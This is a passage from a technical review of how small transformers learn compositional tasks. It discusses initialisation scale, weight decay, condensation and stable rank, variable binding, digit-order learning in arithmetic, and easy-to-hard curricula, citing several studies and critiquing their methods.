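| 5 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The trained embeddings matched the narrow bump well, except for anchors that were far apart. The embeddings had therefore separated much more than the label distributions alone would predict. This suggests that later training amplified the ordered differences, which is the effect that growth in W₁ and W₂ would have.

### After the first steps

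The embedding equation holds only while the outputs are nearly uniform and the weights are close to their initial values. With AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about 10⁻⁵ per update, so at γ = 0.8 it can move by one initial standard deviation in about 1,400 updates, less than one epoch. But the first transformer embeddings that Yao and colleagues show come from epoch 200.

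The theory can explain why the network starts learning the compositional task early, but it cannot show that the final solution is compositional. Embeddings in numerical order would help the network whether it applies each anchor's operation or interpolates between familiar pairs.

In *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, Chen and Luo (2025) analyse a one-layer transformer that sorts sequences into two classes. They expand the loss in powers of the initial weight size ε. The leading term that depends on the weights is proportional to ε³ and contains the value matrix and the two feed-forward matrices, but not the query and key matrices. The value and feed-forward matrices therefore grow first, while attention remains an average.

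During this stage, the value matrix condenses, meaning that its neurons align with one direction, the sum of all input vectors, counted positively for one class and negatively for the other. This direction is the two-class counterpart of the signal from label distributions. Chen and Luo prove that the weights almost always escape from a small random start, with explosive growth of the same form as da/dt = a². Their proof of condensation also assumes that the weights already meet certain alignment conditions. In their experiment on anchor data, the share of these conditions that were met approached 100% within 200 steps.

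The loss then reaches a plateau, where the value and feed-forward matrices nearly stop changing. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K now follow

dW_Q/dt = F W_K and dW_K/dt = Fᵀ W_Q,

where F depends on the data and on the matrices that have stopped moving. These equations produce exponential growth, which is fastest along the strongest direction of F. If there is a single strongest direction, both matrices end up dominated by it. Chen and Luo observed this sequence of a fall in the loss, a plateau and then a reorganisation of attention in a one-layer transformer trained on anchor data.

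The analysis helps explain how attention stops weighting all tokens equally, which it must do to find a key among noise tokens. But the theory covers only two classes, and because it treats the input vectors as fixed, it cannot describe how anchor embeddings separate. The experiments track the weights and the training loss, and do not show whether the network can answer withheld anchor pairs.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, made the embeddings trainable and found that the stages can repeat. Their data come from a simple random process in which each token either repeats the previous one or is drawn from a fixed set of frequencies. One token is much more common than the rest. Training a one-layer transformer on these data goes through four stages:

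1. All embeddings align in one direction, with lengths proportional to the tokens' frequencies. The network comes to predict the overall frequencies whatever the input, and attention hardly changes.
2. The query and key matrices grow exponentially, and attention focuses on the common token.
3. The embeddings of the common token and of the rare tokens change in opposite directions, which weakens this focus.
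4. Small differences between the rare tokens open a new direction in the embeddings, and the cycle starts again with the next most common token.

In an experiment with four tokens of frequencies 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01, attention to the most common token rose between steps 350 and 550. The rarer tokens then attended to it less, and their embeddings shrank before growing in new directions. Later repeats of this cycle separated the remaining tokens one by one.

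The fourth stage may indicate how a network eventually learns the memory task. If the rare tokens were exactly alike, the network would get stuck with their embeddings parallel. For three tokens, Chen and colleagues show that a small difference δ in frequency creates an instability that pushes the embeddings away from the shared direction, with a growth rate proportional to δ. Halving the difference would roughly double the time the embeddings take to separate. Memory anchors similarly have nearly parallel embeddings and small accidental differences. However, the comparison is only an analogy, because the data contain no anchors or compositional labels and the theory covers only a single attention layer.

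### When the label distributions coincide

When every token has the same label distribution, as in modular addition over all the numbers, a network has to rely on higher-order signals, which also involve other tokens in the sequence. *Context Staircase* describes these signals and explains why they take effect late.

Each additional token in a signal multiplies its strength by the small embedding size. At the start of training, a signal involving m other tokens is therefore about d^(−mγ) times as strong as the signal from the label distribution. For d = 128 and γ = 0.8, each extra token makes the signal about 50 times weaker, ignoring constants. This penalty disappears as the embeddings grow.

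The clearest test uses sums of two numbers from 1 to 20, with (x₁ + x₂) mod M as the label. If M divides 20, every number has the same label distribution. If it doesn't, some remainders are slightly more common than others, so the distributions differ. The networks needed thousands of epochs to reach 95% training accuracy with M = 4, 5, 10 and 20, but typically only a few hundred with the other values. Even slight differences between label distributions can evidently speed up learning a great deal.

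Another experiment varied which signals the network could use by making its nonlinear function zᴷ, which limits it to signals involving at most K − 1 other tokens. The task was to add two, three or four numbers modulo 50, where the network can tell one number from another only by using all the other tokens together. Networks learned the task when K was at least the number of terms. With a smaller K, they failed completely and their embeddings collapsed into one direction.

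For these tasks, a small initialisation can slow learning. The first update is the same for every number, so it makes the embeddings more alike, which the network must later undo. Early in training, networks with fixed random embeddings outperformed those with trainable ones, because random vectors are distinct from the start. A small initialisation therefore gives the compositional task an early advantage only if the label distributions already contain useful differences.

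Well-ordered embeddings are not enough either. A network with attention but no feed-forward layer developed clearly structured embeddings on modular addition but still failed to solve it.

The theory of the later stage is less secure than that of the start because it replaces the nonlinear function with a polynomial and then assumes that the embeddings have become large. For common functions, the polynomial is accurate only over a limited range of inputs.

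*Context Staircase* thus explains how a network can fit such a task, but not how it generalises to withheld combinations, because the arithmetic experiments trained the network on every possible input. Ali did test withheld pairs, using a permutation task, and offers a simplified model in which small initial weights favour memorisation. In this model, the growth rate of the memorising solution does not depend on the scale of the initial weights, while the growth rate of the compositional solution is proportional to the square of that scale.

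## Which solution does a transformer choose when several fit the data?

The theory of early training leaves open which solution a network finally learns. Zhang and colleagues began this line of work in 2024 with an experiment on that question. They planted an exception in the training data so that a network's answers on one withheld anchor pair would show which of several possible solutions it had learned.

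### The conflict experiment

The experiment uses the four-anchor task, with the tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4 standing for +5, +1, −2 and −8. For 14 of the 16 ordered pairs, the label is the result of applying both operations to the key, x. The pair (3, 4) should give x − 10, but Zhang and colleagues labelled all its training sequences x − 6. They left (4, 3) out of the training data.

Suppose the key is 99 and the anchors are 4 and 3. A network that has learned the two operations from other pairs, such as (1, 3) and (4, 2), will output 89, while one that treats (4, 3) as equivalent to (3, 4) will output 93. Neither output is likely to arise by accident, because no other pair subtracts 10 or 6. For example, a network that treated (4, 3) as (4, 2) would output 92.

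The mirrored answer, 93, is consistent with the training data. Five other mixed pairs occur in both orders, and each has the same label in both. It would be reasonable to infer that order never matters, and therefore that the exception also applies to (4, 3). So the mirrored answer is also a generalisation, but it is about pairs and requires no knowledge of the single anchors.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks with two to six layers and a range of initialisation exponents γ. Networks with small initial weights (a large γ) tended to answer x − 10, while those with larger initial weights tended to answer x − 6, in some settings almost every time. Deep networks with the largest initial weights scored below 90% even on anchor pairs from the training data. GPT-2, a 2019 transformer design with several attention heads per layer, also shifted from x − 6 to x − 10 as γ rose, with four runs per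 setting.

Zhang and colleagues' method of selecting results may make each outcome look more reliable than it is. For every setting and random seed, they tried nine learning rates and kept the highest accuracy for each of the two answers, then averaged over three seeds. The two accuracies reported for a setting can therefore come from different networks. Taking the best of nine also favours less likely outcomes. If each learning rate independently had a 30% chance of producing a compositional network, at least one of the nine would do so 96% of the time. The results show which solutions a network can reach at each setting, but they are a poor guide to what a single run will do.

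### Three phases

In their 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues removed the exception and withheld both (c, d) and (d, c). They trained a GPT-2 model with ten layers and ten heads on 900,000 sequences and sorted the outcomes into three phases. At a weight decay coefficient of 0.01, the phases appear in this order as γ increases:

| Phase | Accuracy on familiar pairs (ID) | Accuracy on withheld pairs (OOD) | What the network learns | Example of γ |
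|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor | Poor | Mostly individual examples | 0.2 |
| 2 | Good | Poor | Anchor pairs | 0.5 |
| 3 | Good | Good | Single operations | 0.8 |

The common default, γ = 0.5, falls in phase 2. Zhang and colleagues distinguished two forms of this phase by changing (d, c) to (c, d), keeping the key and the noise tokens fixed, and checking whether the network's output stayed the same. This test works even when the output is wrong. With the larger initial weights in phase 2, the output often changed, so the network treated the two orders as unrelated. With smaller initial weights, the output usually stayed the same, though it was usually wrong.

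The number of mappings that a network has to learn depends on which anchor pairs the training data contain.

| Unit of learning | All 16 pairs | Conflict data (2024) | Both (c, d) and (d, c) withheld (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operation | 4 | 4 and an exception | 4 |
| Unordered pair | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Ordered pair | 16 | 15 | 14 |

Zhang and colleagues explain the phases by how much the weights must change to reach each solution. A network with small weights has little capacity at first and must enlarge its weights to fit the data. Learning four operations requires less growth than learning 10 or 16 pair mappings, so the network learns the operations. A network with larger weights already contains many varied random features, and small adjustments to them are enough to fit the pairs. With still larger weights, it can fit each example separately. This explanation is a hypothesis,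 but it agrees with the early embedding theory, in which small weights first grow along a few shared directions.

Increasing the weight decay coefficient moves networks towards phase 3, so they can learn to compose from larger initial weights. A rough calculation shows why the initialisation still matters so much at a coefficient of 0.01. AdamW normally multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. Over the roughly 92,000 steps of these runs, with a learning rate that peaks at about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, a coefficient of 0.01 removes only about 7% of a weight's initial value, while a coefficient of 0.1 removes about half.

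The learning rate appears in the same product, so raising it also strengthens the decay. In the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested both settings on a three-layer network at γ = 0.5. Within the range they tried, raising either one increased accuracy on the withheld pair, so γ alone doesn't determine the solution. For this comparison they withheld both (3, 4) and (4, 3), because the planted exception had made training unstable at high learning rates.

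### Inside the two networks

To see how the solutions work, Zhang and colleagues examined two-layer networks with one attention head per layer, trained on the conflict data.

At γ = 0.5, the network had the pair-level solution. Its first attention layer copies both anchors to the last position, where they merge into one vector. The second attention layer adds the key, and the last feed-forward layer turns the combination into a label. Attention adds vectors, so the two orders of a pair can easily give the same sum. This is probably why the exception spreads to the mirrored pair. Zhang and colleagues plotted the first layer's output vectors for 10,000 sequences, placing similar vectors close together, and found that mirrored pairs shared clusters.

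At γ = 0.8, the network learned the compositional solution. Its first attention layer copies the key to both anchors' positions, so each anchor combines with the key separately. The second attention layer then moves both results to the last position, where the network combines them into an answer.

This circuit can represent an intermediate result, such as the 28 in the earlier example of 23 + 5 + 1, but it doesn't simply perform one operation after the other. In the first layer, the second anchor receives the original key, x, because the result of the first operation isn't available yet. The last position may therefore receive something like x + 5 from one anchor and x + 1 from the other, which is enough to compute x + 6. If the order of the operations mattered, the last feed-forward layer would have to apply the second operation to the first result.

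The internal vectors support this account. Key 36 with anchors (3, 3) and key 30 with anchors (2, 2) both have the label 32. In the compositional network, the vectors that reach the last position are nearly parallel when the labels are equal, so the last feed-forward layer has to learn only one link for each label. In the pair-level network, these vectors have low similarity even when the labels are equal, so the last layer has to learn a separate link for each combination of key and anchor pair.

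The same pattern appears halfway through the calculation. In the compositional network, the vectors at the first anchor's position were similar when the first operation gave the same result. For example, key 30 with anchor 1 and key 34 with anchor 2 both give 35.

Attention patterns show where information can flow, but not whether the output depends on it. To test this, Zhang and colleagues in 2025 cut selected connections in two-layer networks by setting their attention weights to zero after softmax. This removes one token's contribution without increasing the others'.

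One test removed the key, so that the output could depend only on the anchors and the noise. In phase 1, the outputs for different anchor pairs overlapped. In phase 2, they formed clear clusters. As in the swapping test, mirrored pairs had separate clusters when the initial weights were larger and shared a cluster when the weights were smaller. But a compositional network also gives mirrored pairs the same output, so this test can't distinguish phase 3 from the form of phase 2 in which mirrored pairs share a cluster.

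Removing the second anchor distinguishes the phase 2 network from the phase 3 network. The output then depends on the key and the first anchor. Zhang and colleagues compared inputs that give the same result after one operation, such as 30 + 5, 34 + 1, 37 − 2 and 43 − 8, which all equal 35. Inputs with equal results produced similar outputs in phase 3 but mostly dissimilar ones in phase 2. In the phase 3 network, information about what the first anchor does to the key therefore affects the output.

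A network never sees inputs with a missing anchor during training, so what it does in these tests may differ from what it computes in normal use. The masking test, the internal vectors and the answers on withheld pairs all agree, which is more convincing than any one of them alone.

### Signs of a simpler network

Zhang and colleagues expected the compositional network to be the simpler one and looked for evidence in its weights. They first looked for condensation, in which neurons align in a few directions. Many of the neurons then respond to their input in the same way, so a wide layer acts like a narrower one.

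The experiments measured condensation by the cosine similarity between neurons in the first layer's query matrix. The 2025 experiments found no clear condensation in phase 1, mild condensation in phase 2 and strong condensation in phase 3. In the 2024 experiments, condensation increased with the learning rate and with weight decay, which had also made composition more likely.

The network has to tell the tokens apart, so their embeddings can't all align. But in phase 3 they formed an ordered pattern that was absent in phases 1 and 2, with numbers arranged in steps of 3 along one direction and 4 along another. These steps match the differences between the operations. Replacing "add 5" with "add 1" lowers the label by 4, so a key that is larger by 4 restores it. Replacing "add 1" with "subtract 2" lowers the label by 3. All other differences between the four operations are sums of 3s and 4s.

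The order in the embeddings developed gradually. Zhang and colleagues tracked the embeddings of a network with small initial weights and found that variation grew first along one direction. It then grew along other directions as the network needed them to fit the data, and stopped growing once the network had fitted the data.

To compare many networks with one number, they used the stable rank of the first layer's query matrix. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of a matrix measure how strongly it acts along different directions. The stable rank is

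R = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

For example:

- singular values 10, 10, 10 and 10 give R = 400/100 = 4;
- singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 give R = 103/100 = 1.03.

Both matrices have an ordinary rank of 4, but the second acts almost entirely along one direction. In the GPT-2 models, the stable rank, averaged over three runs, fell from each phase to the next and varied little between settings in the same phase.

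The stable rank doesn't change if all the weights shrink by the same factor, so small weights alone don't produce a low value. But it does depend on how much of the random initialisation remains. For example, a 400 × 200 query matrix (the size in the 2024 networks) starts with a stable rank of about 69 whatever the value of γ. Suppose that training then adds the same change to two of these matrices, along a single direction with singular value 5. The stable rank becomes about 8.5 if the matrix started at γ = 0.5 and about 1.2 if it started at γ = 0.8, solely because the leftover noise differs.

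Leftover noise could explain some of the reported differences in stable rank. It also makes aligned neurons look less alike, which affects the measurements of condensation. The ordered embeddings and similar internal vectors are harder to explain by noise, because their pattern matches the operations in the task.

### Does low complexity cause composition?

The experimenters set the initialisation, weight decay and learning rate, so they can conclude that these settings affect the solution. They didn't set the condensation or the stable rank, which could both be side effects of the same settings that lead to composition.

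In the cleanest intervention, Xu and colleagues trained two transformers with the same data and initial weights at γ = 0.48, one without weight decay and one with a coefficient of 0.8. Decay shrank the first layer's query and key matrices and aligned their rows, and the network with decay was much more accurate on the two withheld pairs. However, each condition was run only once. Decay also acted on every trainable weight, including the embeddings, so the result can't show whether the aligned rows helped the network compose.

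Xu and colleagues also use a network with one hidden layer of 200 neurons, trained on four data points, to explain how weight decay can align neurons when the initial weights are large. Starting from γ = 0.4, the network fitted the points within a few hundred updates, while its neurons still pointed in scattered directions. Decay then shrank the neurons until about update 16,000, and by update 80,000 those still active had condensed into tight groups. Without decay, the network fitted the data quickly, but its neurons never condensed. With small initial weights and no decay, most of the active neurons condensed, but fitting took longer.

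In this explanation, alignment comes from a small error that decay prevents the network from removing. For a single data point with target y, the error settles near

−λy / (K + λ),

where K measures how strongly changes in the weights affect the output. K falls as the weights shrink, so the error grows. The error turns each neuron towards one of a few directions, and the pull strengthens as the error grows. The theory covers only this simple kind of network, without attention.

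Small initial weights and strong weight decay each lead to condensation, and in transformers both also favour composition. This makes a direct link between condensation and composition more plausible, though still unproven. A more direct test would keep γ and weight decay fixed and restrict the query matrix to a few directions. If low complexity causes composition, the restricted network should compose even with large initial weights.

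If a network with small initial weights learns single operations, examples that break the rule should slow its training, because they conflict with what it learns from other pairs. They should hardly affect a network that learns pairs. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested this prediction by giving mirrored pairs, such as (a, b) and (b, a), the same rule-breaking mapping. They varied the number of these groups and ran nine trials per setting. At γ = 0.5, the number of epochs needed to fit the data stayed about the same. At γ = 0.8, it increased with the number of rule-breaking groups.

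When only (a, b) and (b, a) broke the rule, the network with small initial weights was slow to learn not only those two pairs but also (a, a) and (b, b), which followed it. If the network stored each pair separately, the exceptions would not be expected to make (a, a) harder to learn. Zhang and colleagues suggest that slow learning could help to find mislabelled examples in a dataset.

Rule-breaking pairs also change which solution is simplest. A network that composes must learn four operations, plus one exception for each group that breaks the rule. If all six groups of mixed pairs break it, composition takes 4 + 6 = 10 mappings, as many as learning the ten unordered pairs. A preference for fewer mappings then no longer favours composition.

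### More simplicity is not always better

If condensation led to composition in proportion to its strength, the most condensed networks should do best on withheld pairs. Ali tested this on the permutation task with 40 runs, using eight seeds at each of five levels of weight decay and a multiplier of g = 0.8. The measure was the participation ratio of the value matrices, (Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ². It ranges from 1, when a matrix acts along a single direction, to 64, when it acts equally along all of them. Ali measured it 20% of the way through training and compared it with the final accuracy on withheld pairs:

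| Weight decay | Mean participation ratio | Mean accuracy on withheld pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 14% |
| 0.0003 | 38.2 | 68% |
| 0.001 | 32.5 | 93% |
| 0.003 | 25.6 | 28% |
| 0.01 | 21.6 | 11% |

Accuracy rose and then fell as the matrices condensed, so its correlation with condensation across all runs was weak (0.25). Ali attributes the failures of the highly condensed networks to excessive regularisation. If weight decay was so strong that these networks couldn't fit their training data either, their failures don't contradict the idea that the simplest solution that fits is compositional. They still show that condensation alone is not a reliable sign of composition. Ali also found that the smallest initial weights were not the best, which is relevant to the timing of weight decay.

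The best weight decay strength also seems to depend on what the network has to learn. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) compared composition with analogy, in which a network carries a pattern of relations over from one set of items to another. Coefficients of 0.01 and 0.1 sped up the learning of analogies. A coefficient of 1 prevented it, although the networks still learned to compose. The paper concludes that smaller weights alone cannot explain how networks learn analogies.

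In one sorting task, the simpler solution generalises worse. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different numbers, which requires only one attention layer. When they removed the second attention layer after training, accuracy either stayed at 100% or fell to almost zero, depending on the random seed. Some networks had therefore learned a single-stage solution, and others a two-stage solution that needs both layers.

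Single-stage and two-stage networks both sorted sequences of the training length perfectly. On longer sequences, the two-stage networks remained almost perfect, while the single-stage networks failed because the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted sequence were smaller. For 16 numbers from 1 to 128, the average gap is about 7.6, but if all 128 numbers are present, every gap is 1. Single-stage networks can't sort consecutive numbers even in short sequences, but such sequences are so rare in training that this weakness hardly affects accuracy. In the two-stage networks, the first attention layer mostly handles the small gaps and the second handles the large ones.

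Gatmiry and colleagues could also control which solution appeared, by changing the relative size of the initial weights in the two layers. They trained 100 networks per condition:

| Standard deviation, first layer | Standard deviation, second layer | Networks with the two-stage solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26% |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0% |

A change of 20% or 30% in one layer was enough to decide the outcome, and a single exponent γ for the whole network doesn't capture this kind of difference. Using few seeds can also hide a solution. Given the 26% in the first row, three runs at that setting would all produce the single-stage solution about 41% of the time, leaving an experimenter with no sign that another solution existed. Zhang and colleagues used three seeds per setting for their phase diagrams.

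The difficulty of the task also affected which solution the networks learned. Nearly all the networks that sorted numbers up to 64 learned the single-stage solution, while most of those that sorted numbers up to 512 learned the two-stage one. Wider embeddings made the two-stage solution less common. With numbers up to 256, every network with embeddings of length 32 used both stages, and none with length 80 did.

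The result was reversed for the related task of finding the smallest number in a sequence, where the single-stage networks generalised better to longer sequences. The two-stage networks have trouble when many numbers lie close to the minimum, which happens more often as sequences get longer. The single-stage networks handle those inputs better but are weaker when numbers repeat. In both tasks, the solution that generalised was the one for which the inputs it handled poorly stayed rare in longer sequences, whether it used one attention layer or two.

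## In what order are the parts of a composite skill learned?

If experimenters can test each part of a composite skill separately, the order in which a network learns the parts and the whole gives evidence about whether it composes them that final accuracy can't. If the network masters the composite skill before one of its supposed parts, the skill can't depend on that part, at least in the form tested. If the part comes first, the network may be reusing it or may have learned the two independently, so experimenters also have to look inside the network to tell which.

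The anchor tasks don't allow this comparison, because every sequence has two anchors and no example asks for a single operation.

### Variable assignment and modular addition

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) designed a task with parts they could test separately. Each sequence assigns numbers to variables and then asks for a sum modulo 59. For example, after c = 1, f = 17 and a = 42, the answer to f + 19 is 36. There are 12 variables, and a sum can contain none, one or two of them. A sum such as 17 + 32 tests addition alone, while f + 19 also requires the network to look up the value of f.

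The network has two layers with one attention head each, and a feed-forward layer only after the second. It trained on freshly generated sequences, with two restrictions:

- About 30% of the 59² = 3,481 ordered pairs of numbers never occur as a sum, either directly or through variables. If 1 + 3 is missing, so is c + 3 after c = 1.
- Some variables occur in only one of the two operand positions. For example, training might include 14 + b but never b + 14.

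The trained network correctly answered 99.4% of tests on number pairs missing from training, and 99.6% of tests with variables in unfamiliar positions. Training may have included some of the missing sums in reverse order, such as 3 + 1 for 1 + 3. But if the experimenters removed each ordered pair independently, reversed sums would cover only about 70% of the missing ones, so the network must have learned more than how to swap the numbers.

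In further runs with varied training data, the network needed to see at least a quarter of the number pairs to generalise to all direct sums. To handle two variables, it needed about one two-variable sequence for every five without variables. The ability to add was therefore not enough without examples that combined addition with looking up variables.

### One addition module for both kinds of input

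The trained network works in three steps:

1. In the first attention layer, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it and picks up a tag for that variable. The equals sign attends to the two operands, so it picks up the tags of any variables in the sum.
2. In the second attention layer, the equals sign attends to the numbers with matching tags. If an operand is already a number, it attends to that number directly.
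3. The feed-forward layer receives the sum of two number vectors and computes the answer.

Exoo and colleagues compared sequences that express the same sum in different ways, such as 3 + 4 and b + d after b = 3 and d = 4. The vectors that reached the feed-forward layer were nearly identical. They then ran the addition module alone on all 3,481 pairs of numbers, and it was correct for 99.94% of them. The network therefore appears to use the same weights for addition whether it receives the numbers directly or through variables.

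The detailed analysis covers only one trained network. A second run showed the same sudden improvements at different times.

### Three phases of learning

| Phase | Timing | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | First 5,000 steps | Accuracy on sums without variables reaches almost 100% |
| Assignment | Jump between steps 5,300 and 5,400 | The equals sign starts to find the numbers assigned to variables |
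| Refinement | Jump between steps 14,500 and 16,000 | Accuracy on unfamiliar variable positions catches up |

The phases overlap somewhat. By the end of the first phase, a simple classifier could already identify the variable from the vector of its assigned number about 80% of the time.

The last jump mostly involved the variable b. Until then, the network failed on every two-variable sum with b on the right, because the equals sign attended too weakly to b. (The paper's task description doesn't allow b on the left, but its account of this jump treats b on the right as the missing case, so one of the two must be a mistake.) For about 9,000 steps, the network could add and look up variables but couldn't combine these skills in every arrangement.

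The training data probably explain why addition came first. Sums without variables train addition directly, but no sequence trains variable lookup alone. Looking up a number also doesn't help until the network can add. In modular addition, all 59 answers are about equally likely if either operand is unknown.

### How addition can help the network learn assignment

Exoo and colleagues also analyse a single training step in a simplified model. They assume that the addition module and the variable tags are already in place, and that each sequence contains one assignment. Suppose that the sum combines a visible number m with a variable whose value is n. The equals sign gives attention ρ₁ to m and a much smaller amount, ρ₂, to n. The addition module then gives the following scores:

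- ρ₁² to the answer 2m;
- ρ₂² to the answer 2n;
- 2ρ₁ρ₂ to the correct answer, m + n.

Training raises the correct score, and more attention to n does this. The other two scores contribute nothing on average. Since n and the equals sign carry the same variable tag, the update strengthens attention between matching tags. Its main term is

Σ_v t_v (t_v + p)ᵀ,

where t_v is the tag of variable v and p is the position vector of the equals sign. The part with p also draws some attention to every assignment, whatever its variable.

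The analysis assumes that the network can already add, so it explains how the network could then learn to look up variables, but not why it learns addition first. The result also requires far more numbers (N) and positions (T) than variables (V). In the experiment, N = 59, T = 16 and V = 12. The error term V(1/N + 1/T) is therefore about 0.95, ignoring constants, which is nearly as large as the main term's coefficient of 1.

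### Shortcuts can come first

Transformers can sometimes learn to look up variables without first learning another skill. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs that set variables equal to numbers or other variables. The network had to follow up to four assignments to find a variable's value.

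At first, the network guessed among the digits and was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy jumped to 56% when it began to choose the number in the first or second line often, since long chains of assignments tend to start there. Much later, the network built a more general method on top of this shortcut by learning to follow the assignments, and accuracy rose above 99%. The final network still used the shortcut for some programs with the answer in the first line.

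### The highest digit first

*Shattered Compositionality* trained six-layer transformers on a million sums of four numbers from 0 to 999. The models learned the digits of the answer in order from thousands to units, whereas people usually add by starting with the units and carrying to the left.

Writing the answer backwards, so that the network produces the units first, didn't change this order and slowed training. The order also stayed the same with other arrangements of the output digits, with different random seeds, and in networks with up to 100 million parameters.

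One of the paper's sums shows how a network can predict a high digit without understanding carries:

349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1,740.

The hundreds digits, 3, 1, 3 and 9, add up to 16, so they contribute 1,600 to the total. The remaining parts, 49, 02, 82 and 07, can't exceed 99 each, so they contribute at most 396. The answer must lie between 1,600 and 1,996, so its first digit is 1.

The hundreds digit is less certain. The carry from the lower columns could be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the digit could be 6, 7, 8 or 9. For random numbers, a carry of 1 is the most likely, so guessing 7 would be right about 47% of the time. Here 7 is right, because 49 + 2 + 82 + 7 = 140, which gives a carry of 1.

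Across all such sums, the hundreds digits alone determine the thousands digit 70% of the time, and the best guess from them would be right about 94% of the time. The units digit has no such partial solution. In the example, 9 + 2 + 2 + 7 = 20, so the last digit is 0, but if one of the four digits were hidden, every last digit from 0 to 9 would be equally likely.

Knowing whether a column produces a carry can make one of its digits informative about the answer. For example, if the units column produces no carry, its digits add up to at most 9, so if one of them is 9, the last digit of the answer is also 9.

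The experimenters tested whether the higher digits help the network learn the lower ones by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit. The error rates for the other three digits stayed near 90%, the rate for guessing. They also stayed there when the experimenters kept the correct answers but wrote them backwards and removed the thousands digit from the loss, so noisy labels can't be the whole explanation. Randomising the units digit didn't prevent the network from learning the higher digits.

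The dependence is sometimes less strict. When the network wrote its answers in the usual order, randomising the hundreds digit only delayed learning of the lower digits. The tens digit took about 125,000 steps to learn instead of 25,000, and the units digit took 200,000 instead of 40,000.

Other experiments also found that networks learned the high digits first. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), a network adding two numbers of up to four digits learned the first digit of the answer while its overall loss was still on a plateau. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) reports the same order. But in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), the network learned the digits fairly independently and the units digit quickly reached the lowest loss, so the order depends on the set-up.

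Results on multiplication support an explanation based on correlations. When networks multiplied a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, they learned the digits of the answer starting from both ends. The last digit of the product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and knowing just one of those digits can narrow down the possibilities. For example, an even multiplier always gives an even last digit.

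### When partial skills interfere

Learning several skills at once can cause errors. In *Shattered Compositionality*, networks learn to sort four numbers with three or four digits each. The correct method is to compare lengths first, and digits only when the lengths are equal. Early in training, networks often compared the first digits regardless of length. Given 2774, 524, 996 and 875, they would begin the sorted list with a 2, as if 2774 were the smallest. The error rate in tests of this kind peaked at nearly 80%.

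Some interference lasted until the end of training. The networks sometimes mixed digits from two inputs to form numbers that weren't in the list. This happened in 6.6% of tests where two comparisons between digits conflicted, and in 3.6% where they agreed. On ordinary test data, the final error rate was 1.7%.

### Why long compositions need short ones

If a task has many steps, a network may get no useful signal from partial knowledge of them. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, study this with a task that alternates between two kinds of permutation:

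f(σ, x) = (σ_k ∘ π_k ∘ … ∘ σ₁ ∘ π₁)(x).

The starting item x is one of N items. The permutations σ₁ to σ_k appear in the input and change with every example. The permutations π₁ to π_k are fixed but hidden, so the network has to learn them from the answers. One hop consists of a hidden permutation followed by a visible one.

A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can represent the solution for k hops by combining neighbouring hops in parallel, so five layers are enough for 16 hops.

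Finding this solution from 16-hop examples alone is much harder. Suppose that there are five items and a learner has three of the five entries right in every hidden permutation. It will answer one-hop questions correctly 60% of the time, 40 percentage points above chance. Each further hop halves this advantage, because the visible permutations scramble any error. It falls to 5 points for four hops and about 0.001 points for 16, so the learner would need more than a billion examples to distinguish its partial knowledge from luck. (These figures are calculated from the task's definition.)

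Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this for learners that use data only through averages measured with limited precision, a common stand-in for gradient training. If such learners see only k-hop examples, the number of queries or examples they need grows exponentially with k. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) points out that hardness results of this type usually show that some function in a class is hard to learn, without establishing how hard any particular function is.

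A curriculum avoids the exponential growth. Wang and colleagues train the model first on one hop, then on two, four and so on up to k. Each stage teaches one layer to combine two results from the layer below. The number of examples required grows only polynomially with N and k.

Training on all these lengths at once also works, though the short examples are still essential. Until one layer has learned its part, the layers above it receive almost no gradient, so the network learns the lengths from shortest to longest even though the data are mixed.

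These proofs apply to a simplified transformer, with no feed-forward layers and with value matrices fixed in advance to suit the solution. In an experiment, a standard transformer succeeded when trained on a mixture of one, two and four hops, but failed when trained on four hops alone.

In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained pretrained language models further, using either an easy-to-hard schedule or random sampling from the same range of difficulties, and found no consistent difference. For example, they used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model with about one billion parameters on word problems of one to five steps. On problems with at least 11 steps, its accuracy rose from 3% to 27% with random sampling and to 28% with the schedule. Both versions included easy problems, so the result agrees with the theory that a mixture is enough.

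Whether training includes short compositions can matter more than their order. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts helped only if the model's earlier training included two-part problems. Being able to solve the individual parts wasn't enough. The paper notes that other researchers taught composition by reinforcement learning from the parts alone, so two-part examples may not always be necessary.

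A learner could also create its own shorter problems. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can greatly reduce the number of intermediate answers a teacher has to supply for a long computation. The proof assumes a learner that sees only the current state and the next input, so it doesn't cover transformers that attend to the whole sequence.

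### Do the two 2026 results conflict?

The results of Exoo and colleagues and *Shattered Compositionality* are compatible. In both cases, the network first learns what it can use immediately to reduce its loss, but this differs between the tasks. In the variable task, many examples train addition alone, and a modular sum has no leading digit to estimate. In the digit task, no example trains carrying alone, but the network can estimate the first digit of the answer well from the hundreds digits.

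The word "part" also means different things in the two experiments. Addition and variable lookup are operations inside the network, while the thousands and units digits are pieces of its output. Knowing that the network learns the thousands digit first doesn't tell us which internal operations produce it.

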